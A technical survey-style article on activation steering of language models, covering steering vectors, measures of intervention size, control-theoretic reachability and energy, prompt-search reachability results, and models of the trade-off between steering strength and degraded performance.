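# Controlling Large Neural Networks Through Small Changes to Their Internal States

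## Internal states, interventions and what counts as control

Activation steering changes what a trained neural network does by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. It requires no retraining, and the network computes as it did before once the alteration stops. Researchers have used it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to shift the tone, topic or truthfulness of their text. Less is known about how small an alteration can be and still redirect a longer behaviour, such as a chain of reasoning or a task done with software tools, or about when control requires changing the network itself. Such behaviour may consist of hundreds of dependent decisions, while the alteration may be weak, brief or confined to a few places in the network.

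Whether an intervention controls a model depends on what "control" means, as one experiment shows. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, to explain how to calculate probability. While it answered, they pushed its internal state towards a different subject, body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and tried again, this time writing mostly about probability, although the experimenters were still applying the push. A second language model, acting as judge, gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which belongs to optics. Explicit recoveries like this one occurred in only 3.8% of the steered responses. In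 this case the push clearly affected the model, but it is not obvious that the experimenters controlled it.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers that come from training and stay the same for every input. The results of the operations on a particular input are called activations, so they vary with the input. A frozen model is one whose weights the experimenter does not change.

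A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. A 500-token answer therefore requires 500 of these steps, each of which depends on the tokens already picked.

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer carries a running vector (an ordered list of numbers) up through the stack, and each layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream; papers on steering usually cite Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, for the term. In GPT-2 XL, an older model common in the early experiments, the vector has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024),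 in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, write out the steps for models of this type, which come down to

state after a layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output.

Attention brings in information from earlier token positions. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities.

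Because layers only add to the stream, whatever an experimenter inserts at a middle layer becomes part of the input to every layer above. Attention in those upper layers can also carry the insertion's effects to later tokens. If the insertion changes which token the model outputs, that token becomes part of the text from which the model computes everything that follows.

### The steering equation

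The basic operation is one addition. At a chosen layer and token position,

h becomes h + αv,

where h is the activation vector, v the steering vector and α the steering strength, or dose. With α at zero the model runs normally, and a negative α pushes the opposite way.

The usual way to obtain v is to collect two contrasting sets of examples, record the activations on each, and subtract one average from the other:

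v = (mean of h over the positive set) − (mean of h over the negative set).

Suppose h had only two entries and averaged (3, 1) on flattering answers and (1, 1) on blunt ones. Then v is (2, 0), and a dose of 2 adds 4 to the first entry of h and nothing to the second. Subtracting one mean from the other removes whatever the two sets have in common. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (early 2025) calls this difference of means the most widely used method for computing steering vectors.

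However, only what the sets have in common cancels. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax, answer format and task framing as well as in the intended concept, and the vector includes all of these differences. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) kept the sets close together by using the same multiple-choice question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. The sets still differed in the answer letter. In their data the activations always separated by letter, and separation by behaviour emerged only about a third of the way through the model's layers, which is a reason to check the layer before trusting the vector.

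The size of the push is the dose, α, times the length of v. *Steering Awareness* (2025), by design, keeps each vector at the length the averaging produced, so the same α gives a bigger push for some concepts than for others. If one paper uses a multiplier of 2 and another uses 10, we can't tell which push is bigger without knowing the lengths of the vectors.

Researchers in this field also often use probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect whether some property, such as the truth of a statement, is present. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation vector into a large set of features, few of them active at once and many of them interpretable. Each feature supplies a direction for steering, and the "body positions" direction in the Llama experiment came from a sparse autoencoder. Probes can guide steering too.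 In inference-time intervention, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises it, researchers train one probe for each attention head (a unit within the attention step), keep the heads that best separate true from false answers, and steer only those. A probe by itself shows that information is present in the activations, but researchers need an intervention to test whether the model uses it.

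The idea is older than large language models. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) traces it to image generators, in which researchers changed facial expressions by moving along a direction in the internal space, and to a 2017 "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose value set the sentiment of generated text. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (*Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, 2022) used gradient descent to search for vectors that would make a small frozen GPT-2 produce an exact target sentence. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, 2023) obtained a vector without a search. They ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model and added the difference between their activations during generation. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. But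 one pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, and Panickssery and colleagues (often cited as Rimsky et al., 2024) reported that the method did not work consistently across behaviours and prompts. They instead averaged over hundreds of pairs and added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

### Three meanings of "small"

The first is low energy. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) defines intervention energy as the squared length of the added vector, summed over the places changed and averaged over the test inputs. Because the length is squared, doubling the dose quadruples the energy.

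A change can also be small by affecting few places in the network. Zhang counts the pairs of a site and a direction that have non-zero strength, where a site is a particular layer, component and token position. This count is easy to confuse with the number of adjustable parameters. Stoehr and colleagues compared additive steering vectors with a method that only multiplies existing activations by a learned number. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, with one site per layer, the vectors need 1,459,200 parameters and the multipliers 912. On two simple synthetic tasks, the multipliers worked about as well. But the 912 multipliers cover every token at each of the 48 layers, and the method changes few places only because the training objective drives most multipliers towards zero. A single multiplier can also have a large effect, since setting an activation to zero removes a component's whole contribution.

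The last sense of "small" is short duration. Subramani and colleagues compared adding a vector at every time step with adding the same kind of vector at only the first. They scored the output against the target sentence with BLEU, a measure of overlap on which 100 is a perfect match. At the sixth of twelve layers, adding the vector at every step scored 100 and adding it once scored 99.80, for sentences of up to 128 words, so a change at a single step was enough to determine a whole sentence. That change may still have been large, because the training objective doesn't limit the vector's magnitude. Each vector was also fitted to one sentence and, by their estimate, takes 1,536 bytes to store, against 896 for a text of 128 tokens, so it had room to hold the sentence itself. The method is therefore closer to reproducing a stored sentence than to redirecting a decision, although the vector does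 rely on what the model has learned about language, since random strings of tokens were harder to recover than real sentences.

A worked example shows how far the three senses can come apart. Take a state of length 100 and a steering vector which, after multiplication by the dose, has length 5. At one token the change amounts to 5% of the state. If the push is at right angles to the state it turns it by just under three degrees and barely alters its length. The energy is 5², or 25. Now repeat the push at all 500 tokens of an answer:

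| | One token | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Change relative to the state, at each token | 5% | 5% |
| Layers touched | 1 | 1 |
| Token positions touched | 1 | 500 |
| Total energy | 25 | 12,500 |

Applying 12,500 units of energy at a single token would require a vector of length 112, which is longer than the state itself. So one can accurately describe the sustained push as either a 5% change in one layer or a large intervention. Each token position has its own residual stream, so the pushes do not add up inside any one vector. Their effects combine through attention and through the text, and whether those effects grow, cancel or fade depends on the network.

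### Disturbing, shifting and controlling

Almost any push will disturb a model if it is strong enough. McKenzie and colleagues found that weak pushes had little effect and strong ones made the output incoherent, and Panickssery and colleagues saw text quality fall at large multipliers. Incoherent text is a change in behaviour, but not one that anyone chose. One check is to repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length, as *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) does. If the random vectors change the behaviour as much as the steering vector does, the steering vector's direction contributed nothing.

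Shifting behaviour means moving it in a chosen direction. Turner and colleagues did this with a vector for weddings. At the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2 XL's continuations contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without the vector. This strong effect goes well beyond disturbance, but it shows only that the behaviour moved in the chosen direction. Nobody had specified how much wedding talk was wanted, and the count did not measure what else had changed in the continuations.

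*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) separates two ways in which a shift can miss its target. It places texts in a space whose dimensions are measurable attributes, such as reading difficulty and formality, and splits the error into a part along the requested direction (too much or too little change) and a part at right angles to it (side effects). Suppose a user wants difficulty raised by 0.4 and formality left alone, but the rewrite raises both by 0.3. The undershoot is a quarter of the request. The side effects are as large as the change in difficulty, and they score about 0.71 on the paper's measure, which divides the sideways movement by the total movement. If difficulty alone were scored, this result would look decent. The best (lowest) median side-effect score in the paper's main comparison, from Llama-3.3-70B, was 0.718, no better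 than in this example. That comparison tested written instructions, so the figure isn't evidence about activation steering, but the same two errors can occur under any method.

Control in the full sense means bringing behaviour to a specified target with little else changed. Zhang states this as three conditions that an intervention has to meet together:

- the remaining distance to the target, divided by the distance originally requested, is at most ε;
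- the change on a separate set of prompts, which the intervention ought to leave alone, is at most δ;
- the intervention energy is at most κ.

Suppose the aim is to raise a model's refusal score from 2 to 6, and the push raises it to 5.6. The remaining distance is 0.4, which is 0.1 of the original distance of 4. This fraction is 1 if there is no push, and it is also 1 if the push overshoots to 10. On a measure of shift, the overshoot would get the best result of the three because it moves the score furthest.

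Zhang's definition is the clearest available, but it is narrow. It covers only the prompts in the test sets, so success on new prompts must be measured separately. Whether an intervention meets the definition also depends on the tolerances, which the experimenter chooses. Meeting the three conditions for one target is a much weaker result than controllability, which means that the permitted interventions can reach every target in a stated set. Zhang's examples of targets are scores on single answers. For behaviour made of many steps, researchers must first decide whether the whole sequence of steps must match the target or only its end point.

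On this reading, the experimenters temporarily shifted Llama's answer but did not control it, because the text drifted from the subject they had pushed it towards and included unrequested material about optics.

### Structural change and self-directed systems

A structural change is a lasting change to a model's weights, architecture or training. To test for one, an experimenter can remove every intervention, start a fresh conversation and run the same inputs again. If the new behaviour persists, the change was structural. The conversation has to be fresh because text the model produced under steering stays in its input and can keep affecting its behaviour after the steering stops. Ostermann and colleagues describe the weights as a landscape of possible behaviours and the activations as the path through it, so fine-tuning (further training of the weights) reshapes the landscape while steering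 bends the path. The distinction is a little less clear for a vector added at every token, which Turner and colleagues compare to an extra bias term, but such a vector still doesn't persist once the experimenter switches it off.

A self-directed system is one that detects departures from its own course and corrects them. To apply the definition, an experimenter specifies the course in advance (for Llama, answering the question about probability), pushes the system away from it, and measures whether some signal in the activations or the output tracks the departure and whether the behaviour returns to the course. A thermostat meets the definition with respect to temperature. The definition does not require consciousness or free will.

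Steering resistance is a model's return to the topic while steering is still active. McKenzie and colleagues measure it as the share of responses that contain an explicit verbal restart and end with a better attempt than they began with, which excludes recoveries without such a restart. They found no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering, so the restarts are an effect of steering. Either the disturbed activations or the off-topic text already in the answer could trigger the correction, and this measure does not distinguish between them.

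## What control theory says about reaching a chosen state

Controllability is a term from control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how inputs move a system to a desired state. Engineers developed the theory for machines such as engines and rockets, and since 2023 several groups have applied it to language models. For simple systems, it can be used to determine both whether a target state is reachable and how much energy it takes to get there. The results on language models mostly concern whether a target is reachable.

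### Kalman's condition

The usual starting point is a linear system,

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t).

In a linear system, the state x(t) is a list of N numbers describing the system at step t, and the input u(t) is what the controller adds at that step. The matrix A determines how the system evolves on its own, and B determines which parts of the state the input enters. The reachable set from a given start contains every state that some sequence of permitted inputs can produce. The system is controllable if the inputs can take it from any start to any state in a finite number of steps. In steering, x would correspond to the activations, u to the added vector, B to the choice of site, and A to the network's own computation, but this is only an analogy because real networks are not linear.

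Rudolf Kalman's test of 1963 decides whether a linear system is controllable. Put these matrices side by side,

C = [B, AB, A²B, ..., A^(N−1)B],

and count the linearly independent columns. This count is the rank of C, and the system is controllable exactly when the rank equals N. Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, explain the condition by starting the system at zero. An input at the last step enters the state directly, through B. An input one step earlier has also passed through A, so it contributes along AB, and so on backwards. The states reachable from zero are the sums of these contributions. Inputs more than N steps back add no new directions, because every higher power of A is a combination of the lower ones. If the columns miss a direction altogether, no input of any size will move the system that way.

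Suppose N is 2 and A has the rows (0.9, 0) and (0.1, 0.9). At every step, each variable keeps nine tenths of its value, and a tenth of the first variable's value is added to the second. The input enters only the first variable, so B is (1, 0) and AB is (0.9, 0.1). The columns B and AB are linearly independent, so the rank is 2 and the system is fully controllable.

### The price of a target

If this system starts at zero and receives the inputs u(0) and u(1) over two steps, its final state is (0.9u(0) + u(1), 0.1u(0)). Energy here is the sum of the squared inputs. Reaching (1, 0) takes the inputs 0 and 1, at an energy of 1. Reaching (0, 1) takes the inputs 10 and −9, at an energy of 100 + 81, or 181. The first input has to be 10 because only a tenth of it reaches the second variable, and the second input has to be −9 to cancel what remains in the first variable.

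So reaching one target takes 181 times as much energy as reaching another at the same distance from the start, in a system that passes Kalman's test. The test doesn't measure this difference. If the link between the two variables shrank from 0.1 to 0.01, the rank would still be 2, but the inputs needed to reach (0, 1) would become 100 and −90, and the energy would rise to 18,100.

For any linear system that starts at zero, the least energy needed to reach a state x is xᵀW⁻¹x. The matrix W, the controllability Gramian, is the sum of A^k B Bᵀ(Aᵀ)^k for k from 0 to one less than the number of steps. *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015) describes the resulting energy surface as an ellipsoid, so the energy needed can vary greatly with the direction of the target.

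More time lowers the cost. The formula gives these minimum energies for the example:

| Steps allowed | Energy to reach (1, 0) | Energy to reach (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 181 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 50.4 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| No limit | 0.34 | 0.69 |

With a longer horizon, small early inputs have time to pass into the second variable, so the controller no longer needs one huge input followed by a huge correction. The ratio between the two targets falls from 181 to about 2. But the energy required levels off above zero, because the system keeps losing a tenth of what the early inputs put in. *Controlling complex networks* (2012) likewise reports cases in which even much more time does not reduce the energy.

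Whether an intervention counts as "small" depends on whether we measure its strength or its duration. A sustained push can be much weaker than a one-off push and still reach the same target. In this example, an experimenter can't make the intervention both weak and brief.

### Controlling a network from a few nodes

Kalman's test is hard to apply to a large network. It requires the exact strength of every link, and Liu and Barabási point out that high powers of A contain extremely large or small numbers, so rounding errors can make the count wrong. Structural controllability, which C.-T. Lin introduced in 1974, depends only on which nodes are linked. If a network is controllable for some choice of link strengths, it is controllable for almost all choices. A network is not structurally controllable if some node has no path from any input, or if some group of nodes receives links from fewer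 nodes than the group contains. The simplest example of the second problem is a hub that feeds two other nodes. The two nodes always move in a fixed proportion, so an input at the hub cannot set them separately.

In 2011 Liu, Slotine and Barabási used this idea to find the smallest number of driver nodes, which are nodes that need their own independent input. Their method chooses as many links as possible such that no two share a starting node or an end node. Every node without a chosen link pointing at it is unmatched. *Towards Optimal Robustness of Network Controllability* (2019) states the theorem that the number of drivers equals the number of unmatched nodes, or one if there are none. The hub with two followers needs two drivers, because only one of its links can be chosen, which leaves the hub and one follower unmatched. According to *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017), Liu, Slotine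 and Barabási found that dense, homogeneous networks need only a few drivers, and that drivers tend not to be the most connected nodes.

Even as a result about control from few places, the theorem must be read with care, because it counts independent signals and one signal may have to enter the network at many places. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) gives an extreme case. If every node also feeds itself, one signal is enough, but the controller may have to wire it to every node. The count also assumes that link strengths are unrelated. If two unlinked variables receive the same signal, and one keeps 0.9 of its value at each step while the other keeps 0.8, the signal can control both. If both keep 0.9, the signal cannot control them independently. A transformer's residual stream carries every entry forward with the same weight, 1, so the theorem's count does not apply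 to it as it stands.

The objection from energy is more serious. According to *Energy Scaling with Control Distance in Complex Networks* (2018), the expected energy falls exponentially as the number of drivers grows and rises exponentially with the number of targets, the nodes whose final values the controller prescribes. A minimal set of drivers is therefore likely to require a lot of energy. For randomly chosen drivers and targets, *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks* (2018) attributes most of the energy to the few targets farthest from any driver. Extending the two-variable example shows why. If the second variable fed a third through another link of 0.1, setting the third to 1 in the minimum of three steps would take a first input of 100, and so an energy of at least 10,000.

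*Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks* (2019) criticizes the framework itself for assuming linear equations even where researchers apply it to highly nonlinear systems, such as a worm's nervous system. Defenders usually respond that a nonlinear system behaves almost linearly near an equilibrium. Liu and Barabási give the example of a stick balanced on a palm, whose linear approximation is controllable while the stick is nearly upright. This defence covers only small departures from equilibrium, so it is weak for steering experiments in which the model ends up writing about another subject.

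Nonlinearity can also make control easier. *Comment on "Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics"* (2011) notes that nonlinear networks can have several stable states, whereas ordinary linear ones have at most one. In the two-variable example, every push fades. Twenty steps after the system reaches (0, 1), the second variable is down to 0.12. In a system with two stable states, a push only has to move the system across the boundary between them, and it then settles into the new state by itself. Liu and Barabási list this as a known method of control. Only experiments can show whether language models have such states. If they do, a brief intervention could have a lasting effect.

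### Prompts as inputs to a language model

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a random dynamical system whose state is the text in the context window and whose inputs are the user's tokens. A sentence is reachable if the model can produce it with any probability above zero. This is a weak property, since at a high enough sampling temperature (a setting that evens out the probabilities) every string of tokens is reachable, including gibberish. They therefore call a model controllable only if it can reach any meaningful sentence with probability close to 1 in a finite number of steps. They count a sentence as meaningful if it can be assembled from pieces of text on the internet, and they define a meaning as a set of sentences that a given classifier treats as equivalent.

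Their claim that chatbots are controllable in the space of meanings assumes that a well-trained model maps meanings to meanings almost one to one, so that every meaning is the output for some input. Their proof is about tokens, in a conversation where the user and the model take turns writing one token each. For the last several tokens of the context to be controllable, it must be possible to get any next token by choosing the earlier tokens, whatever the most recent ones are. It is enough if running one particular token through all its possible values, with the others fixed, produces every possible next token exactly once.

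That sufficient condition is extremely demanding, because changing one word would have to be enough to obtain any token in the vocabulary, in any context. Soatto and colleagues do not measure whether real models meet it, and they describe their work as a provisional first attempt that leaves out chain-of-thought reasoning.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) measured reachability in Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, when placed before a passage from Wikipedia, would make a chosen token the model's top choice for the next one. The prompt didn't have to be meaningful text.

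For 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens, the search reached the true next token more than 97% of the time. It reached the 75 tokens that the model already rated most likely at least 85% of the time, and targets drawn at random from Falcon-7b's whole ranking 46% of the time. Some of the least likely tokens became the top choice after a prompt of four tokens or fewer, and the prompt length needed hardly depended on how unlikely the target had been. A low probability is therefore poor evidence that an output is unreachable. All these figures are lower bounds, because a failed search may have missed a prompt that works. Still, they are some evidence against the idea that one token could be enough to reach any target.

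Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on how far inputs can steer the output of a single attention layer. The layer receives some fixed token vectors and k control vectors, each of length at most M, and the goal is to produce a particular output at the fixed positions. Without control vectors, the layer's output at each fixed position may have a part at right angles to the desired output, which the control vectors have to cancel. If this part is longer than kγ at any position, no choice of k control vectors can reach the target. For example, if its length is 6 and γ is 2, two control vectors are certain to fail, but the theorem leaves open whether three would succeed.

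The value of γ is

γ = (e^α / g) σ M,

where σ is the most that the layer's value matrix can stretch a vector and g measures how strongly the fixed tokens attend to one another. The exponent α grows with M, with the length of the fixed vectors and with the stretch of the query and key matrices, which set the attention weights. Because α is an exponent, γ can become huge: at α = 10 the factor e^α is about 22,000, and the theorem may then exclude very little. It also covers only one layer of attention, without the MLPs, the residual additions or the rest of the stack. The control vectors do not have to correspond to real tokens, so the limit also holds for an experimenter who inserts artificial vectors beside the fixed ones. It does not hold for a steering vector added to the fixed positions themselves.

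### Estimating reachable sets from samples

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, avoid assumptions about the model's internals. They sample many inputs, run a dialogue with each, score the output on a scale such as formality, and record which scores occur. The scale has to be bounded, so that they can divide it into a finite number N of bins, and the samples have to be independent. Their first theorem gives the number of runs needed:

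m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1−p)).

After m runs, there is a probability of at least 1−δ that the record contains every bin that the inputs hit with probability p or more. For ten bins, with δ and p both at 0.05, m is 104.

To test controllability, they repeat the procedure from several starting texts and keep only the bins reached every time. The second theorem gives the number of starting texts needed to estimate which bins are reachable from at least a fraction 1−α of all starting texts. It needs the same assumptions, and the starting texts must also be sampled independently. With α at 0.1 and the two error tolerances at 0.05, the number is 57. Each reachable set needs a stricter confidence level because an error in any one of them can make the final result wrong. At 99.9% confidence for each set, the test takes about 10,000 dialogues and gives roughly 90% confidence about one property of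 one model under one way of prompting.

"Reachable" means something different here than in Bhargava and colleagues' search. If only one rare and clever prompt produces an output, the search may find it, but the output counts as negligible under the sampling method. Sampling is therefore better for estimating what an ordinary user could obtain, while the search is more useful for assessing a determined adversary.

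In the formality test, models had to write a story at a requested level of formality between 0 and 1, with up to five turns of feedback. Without worked examples in the prompt, none of three small models was fully controllable. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The stories often overshot the target, although the feedback gave both the requested level and the level produced. A model that can reach most of the scale may still not produce the level a user asks for. Larger Qwen models covered more of the scale, but the 14-billion-parameter version still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average in a single turn without examples, compared with 0.33 for levels chosen at random.

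Results also varied by task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly accurate when asked for a string of a given length. The best image generator was off by about 3.5 when asked for between 0 and 20 objects. Cheng and colleagues call controllability fragile, and their evidence supports this for prompting in models of this size. Their framework allows steering vectors as inputs, but they concentrate on prompts. Each guarantee applies only to a particular distribution of inputs, scoring method and set of starting points.

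### Steered states that no prompt produces

Results about prompts apply to steering only if the two reach the same internal states. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, for a steering vector drawn at random, the probability that a steered activation exactly equals the activation from any prompt is zero. The same is true of a difference-of-means vector if each of the two contrasting sets has at least two prompts. An experimenter can construct a vector that forces a match at one token position, but the activations then differ at the next position with probability 1.

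A shift will almost never move one prompt's activation exactly onto another's, because prompts are countable while activation space is continuous. A difference-of-means vector needs its own proof because it is computed from those same activations. With only one prompt in each set, adding the difference to the second prompt's activation would give exactly the first prompt's activation. The theorem therefore does not cover vectors from a single pair, such as the "Love" minus "Hate" vector of Turner and colleagues.

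The proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic, weights that start from a random continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps. They also require the activation function to be real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. GELU and tanh meet this requirement, but ReLU does not because it has a corner. The theorems do not cover the rounding that real models use, although a test on a model with 4-bit weights gave the same practical outcome as the other experiments.

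Those experiments used three models, each with about a billion weights or fewer. An algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations, token by token, succeeded on ordinary activations. It failed at the first token for every prompt when the activations were steered, though it considers only prompts of the original length.

The theorems rule out only exact matches between internal states. Near matches remain possible, and different activations can lead to the same text. Mishra and colleagues found that prompts with 32 to 64 sample exchanges began to reproduce the behaviour that one steering vector caused, even as the activations moved further from the steered ones. The theorems also hold at any steering strength above zero, so they do not distinguish a gentle push from one that wrecks the output. They do mean that a successful prompt is not evidence about steering, or the reverse,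 until someone tests both.

The same questions arise when the controller chooses the weights. *Reachability and Asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer Dynamics* (Alcalde, Ji and Zuazua, 2026) studies an idealised transformer with infinitely many tokens, a continuous series of layers and no nonlinearity in the feed-forward step. The token vectors form a Gaussian cloud, one with a bell-curve distribution in every direction. If the weights can vary freely from layer to layer, they can turn this cloud into any other Gaussian cloud whose covariance matrix has the same rank. For example, a cloud that lies flat in a plane can move, stretch and tilt, but it stays flat. Some targets are therefore unreachable in this model even with complete freedom over the weights, though the model is very different from a trained network answering a question.

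### What existence proofs leave out

None of these theorems about language models gives the energy needed to reach a particular behaviour. Bhargava and colleagues limit the number and length of the control vectors, which is the nearest equivalent, but their theorem can only show that a target is unreachable. As far as the theory shows, two behaviours that steering can reach could differ in the energy they require as much as the two targets in the linear example, or far more.

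The definitions also place no limit on side effects. Suppose that only the second variable in the two-step example has to reach 1. The inputs 10 and 0 are then enough, and the energy drops from 181 to 100, but the first variable ends at 9. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016) finds the same trade-off on a larger scale: the energy falls exponentially as fewer nodes have prescribed final values, because the other nodes can end at any value. In a language model, the properties left unconstrained include the accuracy and subject of the answer. Zhang's limit on off-target change addresses this but requires more energy, as the linear example illustrates.

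The path matters as well as the end point. On its way to (0, 1), the system in the example passes through (10, 0), which is far from both the start and the target. For an agent that sends messages or edits files, such a detour would be part of its behaviour.

Long sequences raise two further difficulties. First, a system may reach a state but be unable to stay there. At (0, 1), the first variable is 0, so the second falls to 0.9 at the next step whatever the input. A constant input can hold only states in which the two variables are equal. Second, even a state that can be held may need continual input, as (1, 1) does, which takes an input of 0.1 at every step.

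The other difficulty is that there are far fewer short prompts than long outputs. Bhargava and colleagues tested single output tokens and left longer outputs to future work. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens. If the model always picks the most likely token, each prompt produces one continuation, so prompts of up to ten tokens can reach at most about one in 65,536 of the possible eleven-token continuations. Most of those continuations are gibberish, but the reachable share shrinks by the same factor with each additional token. One way around this limit is to use a vector of real numbers, which can carry more information than ten tokens, as Subramani and colleagues showed by storing sentences in vectors. Another is to keep supplying inputs while the model runs, as a feedback controller does, choosing each input in response to what the model has just done.

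## Mathematical models of steering strength and feedback

In most steering experiments, the experimenter fixes the strength in advance and uses no feedback. A stronger intervention moves the model further in the wanted direction, but it also damages other abilities, and beyond some strength the extra damage outweighs the extra benefit. Theories of this trade-off cover interventions that are small in strength, but most of these interventions are neither brief nor confined to a few places.

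### A linear gain and a quadratic cost

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derive separate bounds for the benefit and the cost. They measure the benefit with a behaviour score, which is the probability of a wanted answer minus the probability of an unwanted one and so lies between −1 and 1. If the score is B₀ without steering, then at strength α it is at least

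tanh(cα + arctanh(B₀)),

where c depends on the model and on how well the push separates wanted from unwanted answers. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that is nearly straight in the middle. For a moderate starting score, the guaranteed gain is therefore roughly proportional to the strength.

The push also lowers the model's usefulness, which is the probability that it answers an unrelated question correctly. Wolf and colleagues assume that the push adds random noise to the scores of the likely answers to such questions. The noise raises some wrong answers' scores and lowers others, but these effects don't cancel out because the model exponentiates scores to get probabilities. Suppose two wrong answers each start with a weight of 1, and the push raises one's score by 0.2 and lowers the other's by 0.2, relative to the right answer. Their combined weight goes from 2 to e^0.2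 + e^−0.2, or 2.04, an increase of 2%. With shifts of 0.4, the increase is 8%. Doubling the push does about four times the harm, so for weak pushes the harm is proportional to the intervention energy.

As an illustration, suppose we can put both effects on one scale, and the gain is 0.4α and the loss 0.1α²:

| Strength α | Gain | Loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
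| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The best strength is 2, and at 4 there is no net benefit. Putting the benefit and the loss on a common scale requires a value judgement. Someone who cares twice as much about usefulness would set the loss at 0.2α², which halves the best strength to 1.

A very weak push, with a strength of 0.1, gives a gain of 0.04 and a loss of only 0.001. But the gain is linear only if the starting score is not too close to −1. With c at 1, a strength of 1 is guaranteed to raise a score of −0.5 to at least 0.42, but the guaranteed minimum for a starting score of −0.99 is only −0.93. The real effect may be larger, but the model gives little reason to expect that a weak push can bring out behaviour the network almost never shows.

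The theorem gives an upper limit on usefulness, and without steering this limit is above the true value. For plausible values of the constants, the limit drops below the unsteered usefulness only at a steering strength of roughly 3 to 5. At lower strengths, the theorem does not prove that steering reduces usefulness, and the evidence for a quadratic loss comes from measurements.

Those measurements come mainly from Llama 2 13B. Wolf and colleagues steered the base model towards refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements, and steered the chat version in the opposite direction. At a strength of 2.5, every behaviour score had gone from negative to positive, while accuracy on questions about law, genetics and computer science had fallen only moderately. The theory predicted the shapes of the curves better than the strength at which the trade-off occurs. The values of c that fitted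 the curves ranged from 0.5 to 3, whereas a direct estimate from the activations gave 0.1 to 0.4.

### The shape of the response curve

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, follow individual tokens as the steering strength grows. Their theoretical model is much simpler than a transformer. Each context has one vector, and a single linear step turns it into token scores. They also assume that every concept is a separate set of tokens, that a context contains tokens of only one concept, and that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data perfectly.

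In this model, a difference-of-means vector adds αM to each token's score. M is the token's average log-probability in the positive contexts minus its average in the negative ones. The new probabilities are therefore proportional to the old ones multiplied by e^(αM). Suppose we steer towards joy and the only possible tokens are "ecstatic" (M = 2), "happy" (M = 1) and "the" (M = 0):

| Strength α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "the" | Joyful words together |
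|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 37% | 58% | 42% |
| 2 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% |
| 3 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 91% |
| 4 | 73% | 25% | 2% | 98% |

The probability of "happy" peaks at a steering strength of about 2.2 and then falls, because the probability of "ecstatic" grows faster. The combined probability of these two joyful words keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. Raising the strength from 3 to 4 increases this combined probability only slightly and mostly narrows the vocabulary toward "ecstatic".

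Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that almost every token has a peak of this kind, except those with the highest M, which keep rising as the strength increases. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those inside it. The peak's position depends on the context, so no single strength is best for all prompts, and a strength chosen in chat may not suit an agent.

They also derive a quadratic decline in performance, but from different assumptions than Wolf and colleagues. They measure performance by cross-entropy, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to real text. A perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, so a weak push in either direction raises cross-entropy in proportion to α². They conclude that steering always degrades overall performance. This is true of how well the model fits its training text, but steering is often meant to move the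 model away from some of that text.

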